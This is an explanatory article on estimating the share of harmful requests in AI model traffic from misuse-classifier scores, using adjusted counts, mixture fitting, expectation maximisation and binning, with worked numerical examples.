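# Estimating the share of harmful requests in AI traffic from a misuse classifier's scores

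## What is estimated, and why counting flagged requests gives the wrong answer

Prevalence estimation means finding what share of a large collection belongs to some class without checking every item. Epidemiologists do it for diseases, and social scientists do it for opinions. For a company that runs an AI model, the collection is its traffic, meaning the requests that people and programs send to the model. The class is harmful requests, such as those asking for working malware or help with a fraud. The company needs the share to decide how many reviewers to employ and to see whether a new safeguard has reduced misuse. A regulator needs it to judge how large the problem is and whether the company's safeguards are proportionate.

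Reading traffic by hand is slow, and harmful requests are usually rare. If two requests in a thousand are harmful, a reviewer who reads a thousand random ones will find about two. A classifier can check all of the traffic, but the number of requests it flags can differ from the number of harmful requests by a large factor, even when the classifier is good.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

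A misuse classifier is a model that gives each request a score from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning the request is more likely to be harmful. OpenAI offers developers a free classifier of this kind. Its guide, *Moderation*, lists thirteen categories that are scored separately, including harassment, self-harm and illicit advice. The guide's sample output is for a single frame of a war film, which scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. The classifier flags the frame for violence but not for graphic violence.

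The classifier flags every request that scores above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of harmful requests it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign requests it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it, so a company that wants to miss fewer harmful requests normally has to accept more false alarms. The company estimates both rates from reference data, a set of requests that people have already labelled as harmful or benign.

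The calibration curve gives the probability that a request is harmful, given its score. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, warn against treating the score itself as this probability. Among items that all score 0.8, the share that belongs to the class may not be 80%, and deep neural networks tend to give overconfident scores. The relation between score and probability can also change when the developer updates the classifier. OpenAI's guide says that policies built on its scores may need recalibration as the company upgrades the underlying model.

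### What the prevalence counts

Prevalence, written θ, is the number of harmful requests divided by the total number of requests. This definition needs much more detail before a figure for θ is meaningful.

A written policy has to define "harmful". The war film frame belongs in OpenAI's violence category, which covers content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury", but it would not count as misuse under a policy about people who plan violence. A company that uses a classifier built for one policy and reports the result under another changes the quantity it is estimating, however accurate the classifier is. Small drafting choices matter too. In OpenAI's categories, hateful content aimed at chess players is harassment and not hate, because chess players are not a protected group.

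The unit matters at least as much. Suppose that 50,000 users send a million requests in 200,000 conversations, and that 2,000 of the requests are harmful. The prevalence by request is 0.2%. If four users sent 500 harmful requests each, spread over ten conversations per user, then 0.02% of conversations contain a harmful request and 0.008% of users sent one. If 2,000 different users sent one harmful request each, the prevalence by request is still 0.2%, but the prevalence by user is 4%. The two situations call for different responses, because banning one of these users removes a quarter of the harmful requests in the first case and only 0.05% in the second. A share of users also needs a stated period, because more people will send at least one harmful request over a year than over a week.

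A real example from mental health shows how much an estimate can depend on whether it counts users or messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes changes to how its chatbot handles people in distress. According to heise's *ChatGPT*, a German news report on the changes, OpenAI put possible signs of psychosis or mania at about 0.07% of weekly users but 0.01% of messages, a sevenfold difference. These users are not misusing the chatbot, but the choice of unit can change a misuse estimate in the same way.

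A conversation can break the policy even when no single request in it does, because a person can split a forbidden task into steps that each look innocent. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be "spread across messages, or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations". A classifier that scores one request at a time has little evidence of this kind of misuse, and a prevalence measured by request may not count it at all.

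Finally, anyone reporting the prevalence needs to specify which traffic it covers. Many safeguards block requests before the model answers them. If a filter blocks 1,700 of the 2,000 harmful requests in the example, along with about 10,000 benign ones, the prevalence is 0.2% among all the requests people send and 0.03% among those that get past the filter and are answered. Unlogged traffic is a harder problem. If a fifth of all requests go unlogged, and 1% of those are harmful compared with 0.2% of the rest, the true prevalence is 0.36%, which the company could not learn from its logs.

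### The raw count, worked through

In the earlier example, 2,000 of the million requests are harmful. If a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 has a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 1%, it flags 1,700 of the 2,000 harmful requests and 9,980 of the 998,000 benign ones. That is 11,680 requests, or 1.17% of the traffic, when only 0.2% is harmful. The raw count is nearly six times the true number, and only about one in seven flagged requests is harmful.

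The cause is the size of the benign class. One per cent of a very large number swamps 85% of a small one. In general,

flagged share = (true positive rate × θ) + (false positive rate × (1 − θ)).

With these error rates, the flagged share cannot fall below 1% even when prevalence is lower, because false alarms alone would make up about 1% of traffic if nobody sent a harmful request. The table applies the formula to several prevalences.

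| True prevalence | Flagged share | Flagged share ÷ truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.08% | 10.8 |
| 0.2% | 1.17% | 5.8 |
| 0.4% | 1.34% | 3.3 |
| 1% | 1.84% | 1.8 |
| 6.25% | 6.25% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 17.8% | 0.9 |

The raw count is correct only when the prevalence is 6.25%, where false alarms equal misses. It is too high below that prevalence and too low above it. It is also a poor guide to trends. When the prevalence doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%, the flagged share rises by only about 14%, so someone watching a chart of daily flags could mistake a doubling of misuse for an ordinary fluctuation.

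### Why a good classifier can be a bad counter

Accuracy on single requests, the usual measure of a classifier, is the wrong test for one used to estimate prevalence. The classifier in the example labels almost 99% of requests correctly, but one that never flags anything would label 99.8% correctly and give a prevalence estimate of zero.

*Learning to Quantify* (Esuli, Fabris and colleagues, 2023), a textbook on the subject, compares two classifiers on a test set. One makes 10 false positives and 10 false negatives, and the other makes 8 false positives and 10 false negatives. The second classifies better because it makes fewer mistakes, but the first gives an exact count of positives on that test set because its mistakes cancel. Training a classifier reduces the sum of the two kinds of error, while the error in a count depends on the difference between them.

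The count can also be too low, because learning algorithms that aim at accuracy tend to favour the larger class and undercount the rare one. Esuli and colleagues cite an experiment on 5,148 test sets, averaging more than 15,000 items each, in which a standard classifier missed members of the smaller class about nine times as often as it raised a false alarm. So whether a misuse classifier overcounts or undercounts depends on how its developers trained it and where the company set the threshold.

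*Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification* (Forman, 2005) showed this problem in experiments on 21 text-classification tasks. Forman varied the share of positives (items in the class of interest) separately in the training and test sets. One classifier, trained on 100 positives and 100 negatives, scored nearly 90% on F-measure, a common measure that penalises both false positives and false negatives. Its counts were still consistently off whenever the test set wasn't evenly split like the training set. The share of positives in the test sets ranged from 5% to 95%, so even the lowest was 25 times the 0.2% in the example above.

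Forman calls it ill-conceived to fix this by choosing a threshold at which false alarms and misses balance, because the balance depends on the share being estimated. Suppose a company sets its threshold so that the classifier catches half of the harmful requests and flags 0.1% of the benign ones. At a prevalence of 0.2%, the classifier produces about 1,000 misses and 1,000 false alarms per million requests, so the count is about right. If the prevalence then triples to 0.6%, the misses rise to 3,000 while the false alarms stay near 1,000, so the company counts about 4,000 harmful requests when there are 6,000.

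Tasche (2016), in *Does quantification without adjustments work?*, reached much the same result from theory. Counting without a correction can work if the number of predicted positives matches the true number in the training data, and if the prevalence in the new data is the same as in the training data or nearly so. A company that already knew the second condition held would have little need to estimate the prevalence. Otherwise, counting works only if the classifier hardly ever errs. Forman's example is telling German news articles from English ones, which is much easier than telling a criminal's question about malware from a security researcher's.

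### Why averaging the scores fails too

A threshold discards information because it treats a score of 0.51 like a score of 0.99. Averaging the scores over all traffic keeps that information, and the average would be a sound estimate of the prevalence if each score were the true probability that the request is harmful, but most scores are not. A forum post, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, reproduces a description of OpenAI's scores with the warning that they "should not be interpreted as probabilities". The average can then be even less accurate than the raw count. If benign requests score 0.03 on average and harmful ones 0.8, the average over traffic with a prevalence of 0.2% is 0.032, about sixteen times the true value.

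Calibrating the scores on reference data helps less than one would expect. Reference data usually contain a much larger share of harmful requests than traffic does, because labellers need enough of them to learn from. Suppose half of the reference data are harmful, and a certain score is four times as common among harmful requests as among benign ones. A request with that score has a 0.8 probability of being harmful in the reference data. In traffic with a prevalence of 0.2%, benign requests outnumber harmful ones by 499 to 1, so the probability for the same score is only 0.008. Averaging the calibrated scores over this traffic would overestimate the harmful share, because they were calibrated on data in which half the requests are harmful.

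Forman rejects averaging calibrated scores because calibrated probabilities stop being calibrated when the class shares change. This reasoning applies when the shares change but the requests within each class stay the same. Wu and Resnick describe the opposite case, in which the calibration curve carries over from the old data to the new, and averaging calibrated scores is correct. The right method therefore depends on what stays stable, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

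### How counting became a task of its own

Epidemiologists were the first to face this problem. A screening test for a disease is also a classifier with a threshold, and it gives false positives and false negatives. In 1966 Gart and Buck showed how to correct the share of positive tests for the test's known error rates, which Esuli and colleagues regard as probably the first quantification technique on record. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), in the *American Journal of Epidemiology*, called the frequency of positive tests "a bad estimate" of prevalence and gave the necessary adjustments.

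In computer science, Lewis described a task of "counting" class members in 1995, but hardly anyone took it up. Work in the early 2000s estimated class shares, but as a step towards labelling individual items better. Forman's 2005 paper made the share itself the goal and named the task quantification. Under a fuller definition from 2008, quoted by Tasche, a classifier takes one case at a time, whereas the input to a quantifier "is a batch of cases". The first applications were commercial. *A Review on Quantification Learning* (González, Castaño and colleagues, 2016) describes a system by Forman and others that estimated how often each fault came up in technical-support calls, so that the company could spot a growing problem early.

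Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich (2025) treat it as established that counting individual predictions generally gives inaccurate estimates, but practitioners have not always acted on this. Esuli and colleagues report that most entrants in two international contests in 2016 and 2017, which asked for the shares of positive and negative posts on Twitter, simply classified the posts and counted the results.

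The medical precedent also applies less well than it seems to. Esuli and colleagues point out that classifiers usually lack the known and fairly constant error rates that screening tests typically have. Forman's 2005 paper does not address this difficulty, because it considers only changes in the shares of the classes and excludes what it calls class drift, a change over time in the character of a class. People who reword harmful requests to get past a misuse classifier cause this kind of drift.

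## Traffic as a mixture of two fixed score densities

The raw count is inaccurate because it ignores how often the classifier errs. A company that has scored a few thousand labelled requests knows roughly how scores between 0 and 1 are distributed for benign requests and for harmful ones. Its current traffic contains both kinds in unknown proportions, so the scores of that traffic should be a mixture of the two distributions. The company can try to estimate the proportions from that mixture.

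As an equation, the score density of all traffic is

f = θh + (1 − θ)b,

where b is the benign density, h is the harmful density and θ is the prevalence. Statisticians call f a mixture and θ its mixture weight. The company observes f in its logs, takes b and h from its reference data, and solves for θ.

Sorting the scores into bins turns each density into a list of shares that add up to 1. The table uses four bins and a million requests, with a prevalence of 0.2%.

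| Score | b | h | Benign requests | Harmful requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.25 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 948,100 | 100 | 948,200 |
| 0.25–0.5 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 39,920 | 200 | 40,120 |
| 0.5–0.9 | 0.009 | 0.25 | 8,982 | 500 | 9,482 |
| 0.9–1 | 0.001 | 0.60 | 998 | 1,200 | 2,198 |

The company sees only the last column, which gives expected counts. Real counts would vary a little by chance. If nobody sent a harmful request, the counts would be 950,000, 40,000, 9,000 and 1,000. The 2,000 harmful requests lower the first count by 1,800 and raise the others by 120, 482 and 1,198. These differences are the only evidence about prevalence in the binned scores. The count in the highest bin more than doubles, while the count in the lowest changes by only 0.2%.

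### The premises

Getting from the last column to "0.2% of requests are harmful" takes five premises.

1. Two classes suffice. Every request is either benign or harmful, and one density describes the scores of each class.
2. The company knows b, and b is the same in current traffic as in the reference data.
3. The company knows h, and h is the same in current traffic as in the reference data.
4. b and h differ.
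5. The samples are large enough for chance variation not to matter.

Premises 2 and 3 make up the fixed-density assumption. The premise about benign requests is much easier to check than the one about harmful requests. Almost all of a random sample of 1,000 recent requests will be benign, so labelling the sample shows fairly well whether b has changed. The sample will contain only about two harmful requests, too few to tell us much about h.

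The fifth premise applies to the reference data as well as to the traffic. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern proved in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift* (2018) that the smaller of the two samples limits how fast the error of any method can shrink, so a billion logged requests cannot make up for having only 300 labelled ones.

### What has to stay the same

Prior probability shift means that the shares of the classes change but the items within each class do not. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that learns from the handwritten digits 0 to 9 and then has to read binary numbers written by the same people. The digits 2 to 9 no longer appear, but a handwritten 1 looks the same as before. For AI traffic, the equivalent condition is that harmful requests may become more or less common, but harmful and harmless requests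 each keep the same mix of topics, languages and phrasings.

Traffic is unlikely to meet that condition for long, since people ask about different things in different months. González and colleagues note that it is hard to meet or verify in practice. The mixture equation needs only a weaker condition, defined by Vaz and colleagues, in which the distribution of the classifier's scores within each class stays the same. If benign users switch from one programming language to another, their requests change, but b does not as long as the new requests have the same distribution of scores. The weaker condition is also easier to test, because it concerns one number per request rather than the whole text. It requires the company to keep the same classifier or rescore the reference data after an update.

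Prior probability shift fits best when the class causes the features that the classifier uses, as a disease causes symptoms. An epidemic makes the disease more common without changing the symptoms it causes in each patient. A harmful aim also shapes a request, but a person with that aim can change their wording after learning that a classifier scores their requests.

### Why the scores determine the prevalence

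Rearranging the mixture equation gives

f − b = θ(h − b).

In any bin where the two densities differ, the company can find θ by subtracting b from the observed share of scores and dividing the result by h − b. The highest bin gives (0.002198 − 0.001) / (0.60 − 0.001) = 0.002, and the lowest gives (0.9482 − 0.95) / (0.05 − 0.95) = 0.002. When b and h are known and differ, only one value of θ fits the observed scores, so statisticians call θ identifiable.

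If b and h were the same, f would equal b at any prevalence. For example, a classifier that assigned scores at random would produce the same histogram whether none or all of the requests were harmful, so more data would not help estimate the prevalence.

*Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2026) states the condition for any number of classes, which is that the class densities must be linearly independent. For two classes, this means that the densities differ, but for three, differing is not enough. Suppose a company wants separate shares for ordinary use, fraud and security research, and the score density of security research is an even mix of the other two. A thousand extra security-research requests would then have the same effect on the histogram as 500 extra ordinary requests and 500 extra fraud requests. The company could not tell these cases apart without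 a second score or other information, even though all three densities differ.

### The adjusted count

A threshold reduces the histogram to two bins, flagged and unflagged, and the mixture equation becomes the earlier formula for the flagged share. Solving that formula for θ gives the adjusted count:

θ = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags 11,680 of the million requests. Subtracting the 10,000 flags expected if all the traffic were benign leaves 1,680. The classifier flags 85% of harmful requests and 1% of benign ones, so each harmful request in place of a benign one adds 0.84 flags on average. Dividing 1,680 by 0.84 gives 2,000 harmful requests, or 0.2% of the traffic. At a threshold of 0.9, the classifier flags 2,198 requests, which is 1,198 more than the 1,000 expected if all the traffic were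 benign. Each harmful request adds an average of 0.599 flags at this threshold, so the estimate is again 2,000.

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen gave in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*. It has recently spread to research that uses one language model to grade another. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses it to estimate the share of answers that are correct from the share that a judge model accepts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives how the estimator's error behaves in large samples.

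Forman warns that a classifier separates the classes better on its training data than on new data, so the company should measure the two error rates on requests that were not in the training set. The rates and the flagged share must also refer to the same unit. For example, a true positive rate measured on whole conversations cannot correct a share of flagged requests. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a language model that judges the work of transaction agents, estimates that a flagged share of one in ten would mean a true defect rate of 29–56%. But it presents this only as an order of magnitude, because it measured the true positive rate by type of defect and not by conversational turn.

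Vaz and colleagues show that the formula also works with other numbers in place of the flag, including the score itself. The average score over all traffic then replaces the flagged share, and the average scores of the two classes replace the error rates. With the earlier averages of 0.03 for benign requests, 0.8 for harmful ones and 0.03154 for all traffic, the corrected estimate is (0.03154 − 0.03) / (0.8 − 0.03), which equals the true share of 0.002. In experiments on five data sets, with 300 labelled items in each, they found that averaging a classifier's probabilities did better than using its flags in essentially every setting. The true shares ranged from 10% to 50%, though, so the result may not carry over to very rare classes.

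### Comparing thresholds as a check

If the premises hold, every threshold gives the same prevalence estimate, apart from chance variation. Large differences between thresholds therefore suggest that a premise is false. Suppose that 0.5% of the traffic is a new kind of benign request, absent from the reference data, that always scores between 0.5 and 0.9. The threshold of 0.5 then gives a prevalence of 0.79%, while the threshold of 0.9 still gives 0.20%. The estimates differ because two classes are no longer enough to describe the traffic.

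Lecestre proves that, for estimators that fit the whole distribution, the error caused by extra classes of this kind depends only on their share of the data. This result is less reassuring here than when the classes of interest are common, because the new requests outnumber the harmful ones by more than two to one.

Agreement between thresholds is weaker evidence than disagreement. If half of the harmful requests began to score exactly like benign ones, every threshold would give an estimate of 0.1%, and the company would have no sign that it was wrong.

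### The right answer with unlimited data

An estimator is Fisher consistent if it gives exactly the right answer when applied to a whole population instead of a sample. The raw count does not meet this standard. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (Kloos, Karch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 98% of roofs with solar panels and wrongly reports panels on 3% of the others. In a town of 1,000 houses, 100 of them with panels, it counts 125. In a city of 10,000 houses, 1,000 of them with panels, it counts 1,250, which is still 25% too high despite the extra data. The adjusted count in both places is (0.125 − 0.03) / (0.98 − 0.03), or 10%, which is the true share.

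Tasche (2017) proved in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* that the adjusted count is Fisher consistent under prior probability shift, provided that the true and false positive rates differ. The proof is short because the formula exactly solves an equation that holds for the population. Vaz and colleagues showed that the weaker condition on the scores is enough.

Tasche also worked through a numerical example in which the features of the two classes followed bell curves of equal width, two standard deviations apart. Half of the training data were positive, and the positive share of the test data ranged from 1% to 99%. When the true share was 1%, the raw count for the whole population was 16.6% and the adjusted count was exactly 1%. On a single sample of 10,000 items, however, the adjusted count was −0.1%.

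Tasche treats Fisher consistency as a minimum requirement, useful mainly for ruling methods out. The method CDE-Iterate, which repeatedly retrains a classifier and counts its positives, had matched or beaten the adjusted count in other researchers' earlier experiments. But in Tasche's example, its estimate converges to 0% when the true share is 1% or 5%, even with unlimited data.

The guarantee holds only for the kind of change for which Tasche proved it. When Tasche also changed the class densities, making the two classes harder to tell apart in the test data than in the training data, the adjusted count gave an estimate of 15.8% for a true share of 1%. This error was at population level, so a larger sample would not have reduced it.

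### Estimates below zero and above one

For any classifier that does better than chance, the adjusted count is negative when the flagged share is below the false positive rate and exceeds 100% when the flagged share is above the true positive rate. In the running example, the flagged share at a threshold of 0.5 is 1.168%. If the false positive rate measured on the reference data were 1.2% instead of 1%, the company would estimate a prevalence of −0.04%, or about minus 380 harmful requests. Estimates above 100% are unlikely for traffic as a whole but can occur for a suspicious part of it. If the classifier flags 90% of the requests from some group of accounts, the estimate is 106%.

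Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain that such results occur when no true prevalence could have produced the observed share with those error rates. Their example, on HIV among pregnant participants in an East African survey, comes close to this. A rapid test was positive for 12 of 225 people, or 5.3%. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given one false positive among 32 uninfected people. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, but it would have been negative if the validation study had found two false positives instead of one.

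An estimate below 0 or above 1 can come from chance, from poorly measured error rates, or from class densities that have changed since they were measured. Researchers usually replace a negative estimate with 0 and an estimate above 1 with 1, as Forman does. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments are similar, reports zero whenever the share of pairs the model labels similar is below its false positive rate of 3.2%. Clipping an impossible estimate always brings it closer to the true share, which lies between 0 and 1.

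Clipping a negative estimate to zero also hides useful information. A company that computes −0.04% has evidence that something is wrong with its inputs, but if it publishes 0%, readers will take the figure as evidence that there is no misuse. When the prevalence is close to zero, clipping daily figures also makes the monthly average too high, because it removes the negative errors and leaves the positive ones. It is better to average the unclipped figures first.

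The correction fails when a classifier flags no requests, as happened with one batch in *Catching One in Five*. The numerator is then zero or negative, so the formula returns zero or less no matter how common the defects are.

### Choosing a threshold, or using them all

All thresholds give the same answer in theory, so the choice depends on how much each threshold's estimate suffers when the error rates are slightly wrong. *QuaPy* (2021), a paper on a software library for quantification, describes several rules that Forman proposed for choosing a threshold. Max picks the threshold where the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by the most, because this difference is the denominator of the estimate, and a small denominator magnifies every error in the numerator. T50 picks the threshold at which the classifier catches half of the positives.

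Instead of relying on a single threshold, Forman's median sweep computes the adjusted count at every threshold and takes the median, which keeps a few extreme estimates from distorting the result. Kloos and colleagues' version first drops every threshold at which the true and false positive rates differ by 0.25 or less. A US patent on the procedure, *Computing a Count of Cases in a Class* (2009), adds a step that discards estimates outside preset limits.

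According to Kloos and colleagues, Schumacher and others compared 24 methods and found this one the best of those that correct a raw count. Kloos and colleagues then developed a version that did better in three simulation studies. It fits smooth curves to the error rates, takes the mean instead of the median, and replaces the fixed limit of a quarter with one chosen to minimise the variance.

The share of a very rare class is harder to estimate with these rules. The last column of the table shows the results for the running example if the reference data overstate every false positive rate by a tenth.

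| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Flagged share | Adjusted count | With overstated false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95% | 5% | 5.18% | 0.2% | −0.36% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 1% | 1.168% | 0.2% | 0.08% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 0.1% | 0.2198% | 0.2% | 0.18% |

All three thresholds pass the test of a quarter. Max selects 0.25, which gives the worst estimate. The median estimate is 0.08%, less than half the true value of 0.2%, because all three estimates use the same reference data and err in the same direction. The threshold of 0.9 gives the closest estimate, even though it has the smallest denominator. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains why in its analysis of uncorrected counts. The relative error from false positives depends on the false positive rate divided by the prevalence, so it grows as violations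 become rarer, while missed violations reduce the count by a constant proportion. When harmful requests are 0.2% of traffic, most of the usable information is in the high scores, and a method that fits all the bins at once can give them more weight.

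## Fitting the mixture weight to the whole score distribution

In the running example, where 0.2% of a million requests are harmful, an adjusted count at a threshold of 0.9 does not use the 482 extra requests that score between 0.5 and 0.9. Other methods find the θ that brings the mixture θh + (1 − θ)b closest to the whole observed distribution. They differ in how they measure closeness, and when harmful requests are rare, the choice of measure can determine whether the estimate is near the true share or zero.

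### Matching histograms

Distribution matching is the most direct of these methods:

1. Sort the scores of the benign and the harmful reference requests into bins, and record the share of each class in each bin.
2. Sort the scores of current traffic into the same bins.
3. Pick a trial value of θ and compute the share of the mixture in each bin.
4. Measure the distance between the mixture and the traffic.
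5. Repeat with other values of θ, and report the one with the smallest distance.

HDy, which González-Castro and others first applied to boar semen analysis, uses the Hellinger distance. If f is the share of traffic in a bin and m is the share of the mixture, then

Hellinger distance = √ Σ (√f − √m)²,

where the sum runs over the bins. In the running example, the distance is 0.0155 at a trial value of 0%, 0.0070 at 0.1%, zero at 0.2% and 0.0117 at 0.4%. Real traffic never matches a mixture exactly, so the smallest distance is above zero.

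The search has to be fine enough for a rare class. If the company tried only whole percentages, it would report 0%, because 0% fits better than 1%. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich, 2021) mentions ternary search as an alternative to a grid. Ternary search compares the fit at two trial values, discards the part of the range beyond the worse one, and repeats until the range is small.

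DyS, by Maletzke and others, follows the same steps but lets the user choose the distance. González and colleagues run it with ten bins and the Topsøe distance, the settings that did best in the original DyS paper. The Topsøe distance compares both histograms with their average by summing f log(2f/(f + m)) + m log(2m/(f + m)) over the bins.

### How the choice of distance affects a rare class

With perfect reference data, every distance gives the right answer, but the answers differ when the data are slightly wrong. Suppose again that the reference data overstate every false positive rate by a tenth, so that the benign shares in the four bins are 94.5%, 4.4%, 0.99% and 0.11% instead of 95%, 4%, 0.9% and 0.1%. The table shows the best-fitting θ between 0 and 1 for four distances, with the median of the three adjusted counts for comparison.

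| Method | Estimate (true value 0.2%) |
|---|---|
| Median of three adjusted counts | 0.08% |
| Sum of absolute differences (Manhattan distance) | 0% |
| Sum of squared differences | 0% |
| Hellinger distance | 0.17% |
| Topsøe distance | 0.17% |

The bins now imply conflicting prevalences. The lowest bin holds 94.82% of traffic, more than the 94.5% the benign density predicts, which would imply a negative prevalence. The highest bin holds twice the predicted share, which implies a positive one. The first two distances measure absolute differences, which are largest in the bins with the most requests. The Hellinger and Topsøe distances give more weight to relative differences, so the doubling in the highest bin outweighs the 0.32-point difference in the lowest.

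Schumacher and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Forman's mixture model, which uses the Manhattan distance, had about twice the average error of DyS with the Topsøe distance. But the mixture model also used 100 bins while DyS used only ten, so the distance may not be the only cause.

The smallest distance also shows how well the two densities explain the traffic. With the faulty reference data, the smallest Hellinger distance is 0.011. If the densities were exactly right, chance variation in a million requests would leave a distance of only about 0.0007. But if the company had estimated b from only 3,000 benign requests, chance variation in that sample alone could leave a distance of about 0.013, so 0.011 wouldn't suggest that the reference data were faulty.

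### Choosing the bins

Using more bins preserves more detail but leaves fewer labelled requests in each, so each bin's shares are less certain. The bin boundaries matter too. HDy and DyS normally use bins of equal width. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) recommends quantile bins, which each hold the same number of labelled items.

They tested equal-width and quantile bins by pushing all of a classifier's scores towards 1 without changing their order. With equal-width bins, the errors grew and the intervals widened, yet the intervals contained the true share less often. The results with quantile bins didn't change, because the bin boundaries moved with the scores. In simulations, their default of eight bins gave better estimates than four, while 16 or 32 brought no significant further gain and sometimes made the intervals less reliable.

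For misuse, the quantiles need to come from the reference data, not from traffic. In the earlier example, half of the reference data are harmful and 30% of all the reference data score above 0.9, so the top one of four quantile bins lies entirely above 0.9. In traffic, almost 95% of requests score below 0.25, so the boundaries between four quantile bins based on traffic would all be below 0.25. The top bin would then mix the 2,198 requests that score above 0.9 with nearly 250,000 others.

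### Maximum likelihood

Statisticians more often fit a mixture by maximum likelihood, which chooses the θ that makes the observed scores most probable. For binned scores, this means maximising

Σ t log(θh + (1 − θ)b),

where t is the number of requests in a bin. This is also a form of distribution matching. Moreo, González and del Coz (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis*, show that it amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ f log(f/m), between the traffic and the mixture. With the faulty reference data above, it gives 0.17%, like the Hellinger distance.

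The usual way to find the maximum is expectation maximisation, which Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker applied to this problem in 2002. It starts from a guess for θ and repeats two steps. The first computes the probability that a request in each bin is harmful, given the current guess:

p = θh / (θh + (1 − θ)b).

The second averages these probabilities over all traffic to get the next guess:

new θ = average of p over all requests.

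The table works through one round of the running example, starting from a guess of 1%.

| Score | Probability of being harmful | All requests | Expected harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.25 | 0.05% | 948,200 | 504 |
| 0.25–0.5 | 2.5% | 40,120 | 988 |
| 0.5–0.9 | 21.9% | 9,482 | 2,078 |
| 0.9–1 | 85.8% | 2,198 | 1,887 |

The expected total is about 5,460 harmful requests, so the new guess is 0.55%. A prevalence of 1% would have put 6,990 requests in the highest bin, and the actual count is lower, which lowers the estimate. The next rounds give 0.38%, 0.30%, 0.26% and 0.24%, and after ten rounds the estimate is 0.204%. A company that stopped after three rounds would overestimate the prevalence by half. Starting from a guess of zero would not work, because every probability would then be zero and the estimate would stay at zero.

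The last round also gives the probability that each request is harmful, which can help reviewers set priorities. At a prevalence of 0.2%, a request that scores above 0.9 has a 55% chance of being harmful.

Tasche (2021) proved in *Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift* that the likelihood has a single maximum between 0 and 1, as long as the two densities differ for at least one observed score. The iterations therefore can't settle on a wrong local peak. If the densities are known exactly, no other estimator based on the same scores has a smaller variance in large samples, because maximum likelihood weights each bin by how much information it provides about θ. In the running example, the highest bin provides about 96% of that information but holds only 0.2% of the requests.

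Tasche also gives the condition for a zero estimate, which is that the ratio h/b, averaged over all traffic, is 1 or less. If no requests are harmful, the expected average is exactly 1. In the running example the average is 1.73, mainly because requests in the highest bin have a ratio of 600. Maximum likelihood never gives a negative estimate, so a zero can conceal the same problem as a negative adjusted count clipped to zero. A company that gets an estimate of zero should therefore check the average ratio. If it is further below 1 than chance would explain, traffic resembles the harmful density even less than benign requests should, and something is probably wrong with the reference data or with b.

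### Using the classifier's probabilities instead of bins

The version by Saerens and colleagues does not need histograms. It takes a classifier whose score s is the probability that an item is positive in the training data, where the share of positives is π, and adjusts this probability for the current guess at the share in the new data. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, give the formula for any number of classes. For two classes it is

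p = (θ/π)s / [(θ/π)s + ((1 − θ)/(1 − π))(1 − s)].

The second step is the same as before, with the new θ being the average of p over all requests.

The two versions agree when the scores are calibrated on the reference data. If half of the reference requests are harmful, a calibrated classifier would give requests in the third bin a score of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.009), or 0.965. With a guess of 1% for the harmful share of traffic, the formula converts this score to 21.9%, the same as in the table.

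If the scores are not calibrated, the method uses the wrong ratio of h to b for every request. Suppose the classifier doubles the odds of harm in each bin, so that it gives scores of 0.095, 0.833, 0.982 and 0.999 where the calibrated scores are 0.05, 0.714, 0.965 and 0.998. The ranking of requests is unchanged, so the classifier catches as many harmful requests as it would with calibrated scores, for the same number of false alarms. But expectation maximisation converges to a prevalence of 0.62%, about three times the true value. It would converge to 0.29% even if nobody had sent a harmful request.

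Zhang and colleagues report that the method reaches the true shares only if the probabilities are correct for every class, and that weaker forms of calibration are not enough. The binned version avoids this problem because it counts how often each class falls into each bin instead of treating the score as a probability. A company that uses the scores directly has to calibrate them first on labelled data that the classifier was not trained on.

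Neither version relaxes the fixed-density assumption by much. Dividing the top and bottom of the first formula by b shows that the densities affect the result only through the ratio h/b. The method would therefore still work in large samples if both densities changed but h/b stayed the same at every score, which Tasche calls an invariant density ratio. This could happen, but only if benign and harmful requests shifted together in exactly the right proportions. Attackers who reword their requests change h but not b, which changes the ratio.

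### Estimating the prevalence and both densities together

The methods so far treat b and h as known once the company has measured them. In practice, the company estimates them from limited reference data, and an interval that ignores this will be too narrow. Igiraneza and colleagues' method, Precise Quantifier, estimates θ, b and h at the same time. If t is the number of current requests in a bin, u the number of harmful reference requests and v the number of benign ones, the logarithm of its likelihood is

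Σ [t log(θh + (1 − θ)b) + u log h + v log b] + a constant.

The first term is the likelihood of the traffic, as before. The other two tie the densities to the reference data, more tightly when there are more labelled requests. With eight bins, the model has 17 parameters, namely the prevalence and eight shares for each class. A sampling program draws several thousand parameter combinations that are plausible given the data, and the spread of the prevalence across these draws gives the interval.

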